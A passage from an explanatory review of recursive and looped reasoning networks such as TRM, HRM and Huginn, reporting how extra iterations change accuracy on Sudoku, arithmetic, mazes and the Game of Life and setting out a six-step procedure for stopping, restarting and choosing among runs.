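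In the study, 164 runs (individual trained networks) learned their task. Of these, none of the 17 settling runs lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy with extra iterations, but 30% of the marginal runs and 22% of the drifting runs lost more than 10 points. On long additions, for example, the accuracy of some looped Transformers fell from 95% after 32 iterations to 5% after 128.

Settling made extra iterations safe but not always useful. They raised accuracy from 19% to 34% on Sudokus with more blanks than in training, but accuracy stayed at 92% when the task was to find which nodes of a small graph are reachable from a given node. One network without connections along Sudoku's rows, columns and boxes settled fastest of all but solved no puzzles.

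None of the 17 networks in the safety result failed, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%, even if the networks were independent. The three groups also don't fit TRM exactly. Small disturbances grow in its unsolved runs, yet many of those runs reach a solution if they continue. To judge whether extra iterations are safe, one should therefore measure disturbances in solved runs separately.

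A stopping rule can fail when extra iterations make a model less accurate. On one addition test, the language model Huginn's accuracy was 69% after 8 iterations and zero from 32 iterations on, where it gave the same wrong answer to every question. A rule that waits for the answer to stop changing would accept that wrong answer. Choosing a fixed number of iterations from 30 labelled examples restored the peak accuracy.

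Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, found that the benefit of extra iterations depends on the task. They ran one network design on six kinds of problem for more iterations than it was trained with. The extra iterations helped most on Sudoku and on puzzles that ask for the missing operators in an arithmetic expression. They helped little on mazes, on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and on the Game of Life, where the network has to apply a simple rule to a grid a given number of times.

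The Game of Life result is surprising because the task consists of repeated steps. In one trained network, accuracy rose by about two percentage points to a peak between the third and fifth iterations, then stayed flat or fell slightly up to the 24th. The network evidently did not use one iteration per step of the game. The maze result may be specific to the network, since Huang and colleagues raised accuracy on a different set of mazes from 82.2% to 88.9% by increasing the number of iterations from 16 to 64.

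### A decision procedure

1. **Check the rules if the task allows it.** Check after every iteration and accept the first valid answer. For Sudoku and satisfiable formulas, this is safe with any network.

2. **Otherwise, use the halting output to accept answers.** Choose its threshold on separate puzzles with known solutions, and measure what share of accepted answers are wrong. Halting outputs worked well in HRM, TRM and Equilibrium Reasoners. The failures on N-Queens and hard mazes are a reason to test them again for each new task or puzzle size.

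3. **Find out whether longer runs help before relying on them.** Plot accuracy against iterations on the separate puzzles. Several networks gain from longer runs on Sudoku, including one by Hakimi (2026), in *Form Follows Function*, that ran for about 20,000 steps without losing accuracy. Results on mazes differ between networks, and the detailed Game of Life curve comes from one trained network.

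4. **Restart a run that has settled on an answer you cannot accept.** New attempts help HRM, TRM, Equilibrium Reasoners and the message-passing networks, whether they use noise, new starting states or relabelled puzzles. The evidence that continuing a settled run is hopeless comes mainly from the stationary runs of one TRM.

5. **Let a moving run continue until a new one is the better bet.** In one TRM, 16 more iterations solved about 17% of the remaining puzzles just after the normal budget, but only about 2% after iteration 130. If a new run of 16 iterations had an 8% chance, continuing would be better at first and restarting better later. This switching rule is a calculation from one network's solving times, and none of these studies has tested it.

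6. **Choose among finished runs by the rule check, then by the halting output.** Selection by the halting output has worked in TRM and in message-passing networks. Use the smallest update only if it identifies right answers on the separate puzzles. The evidence for that method comes from Equilibrium Reasoners, and it was unreliable in ordinary TRM.
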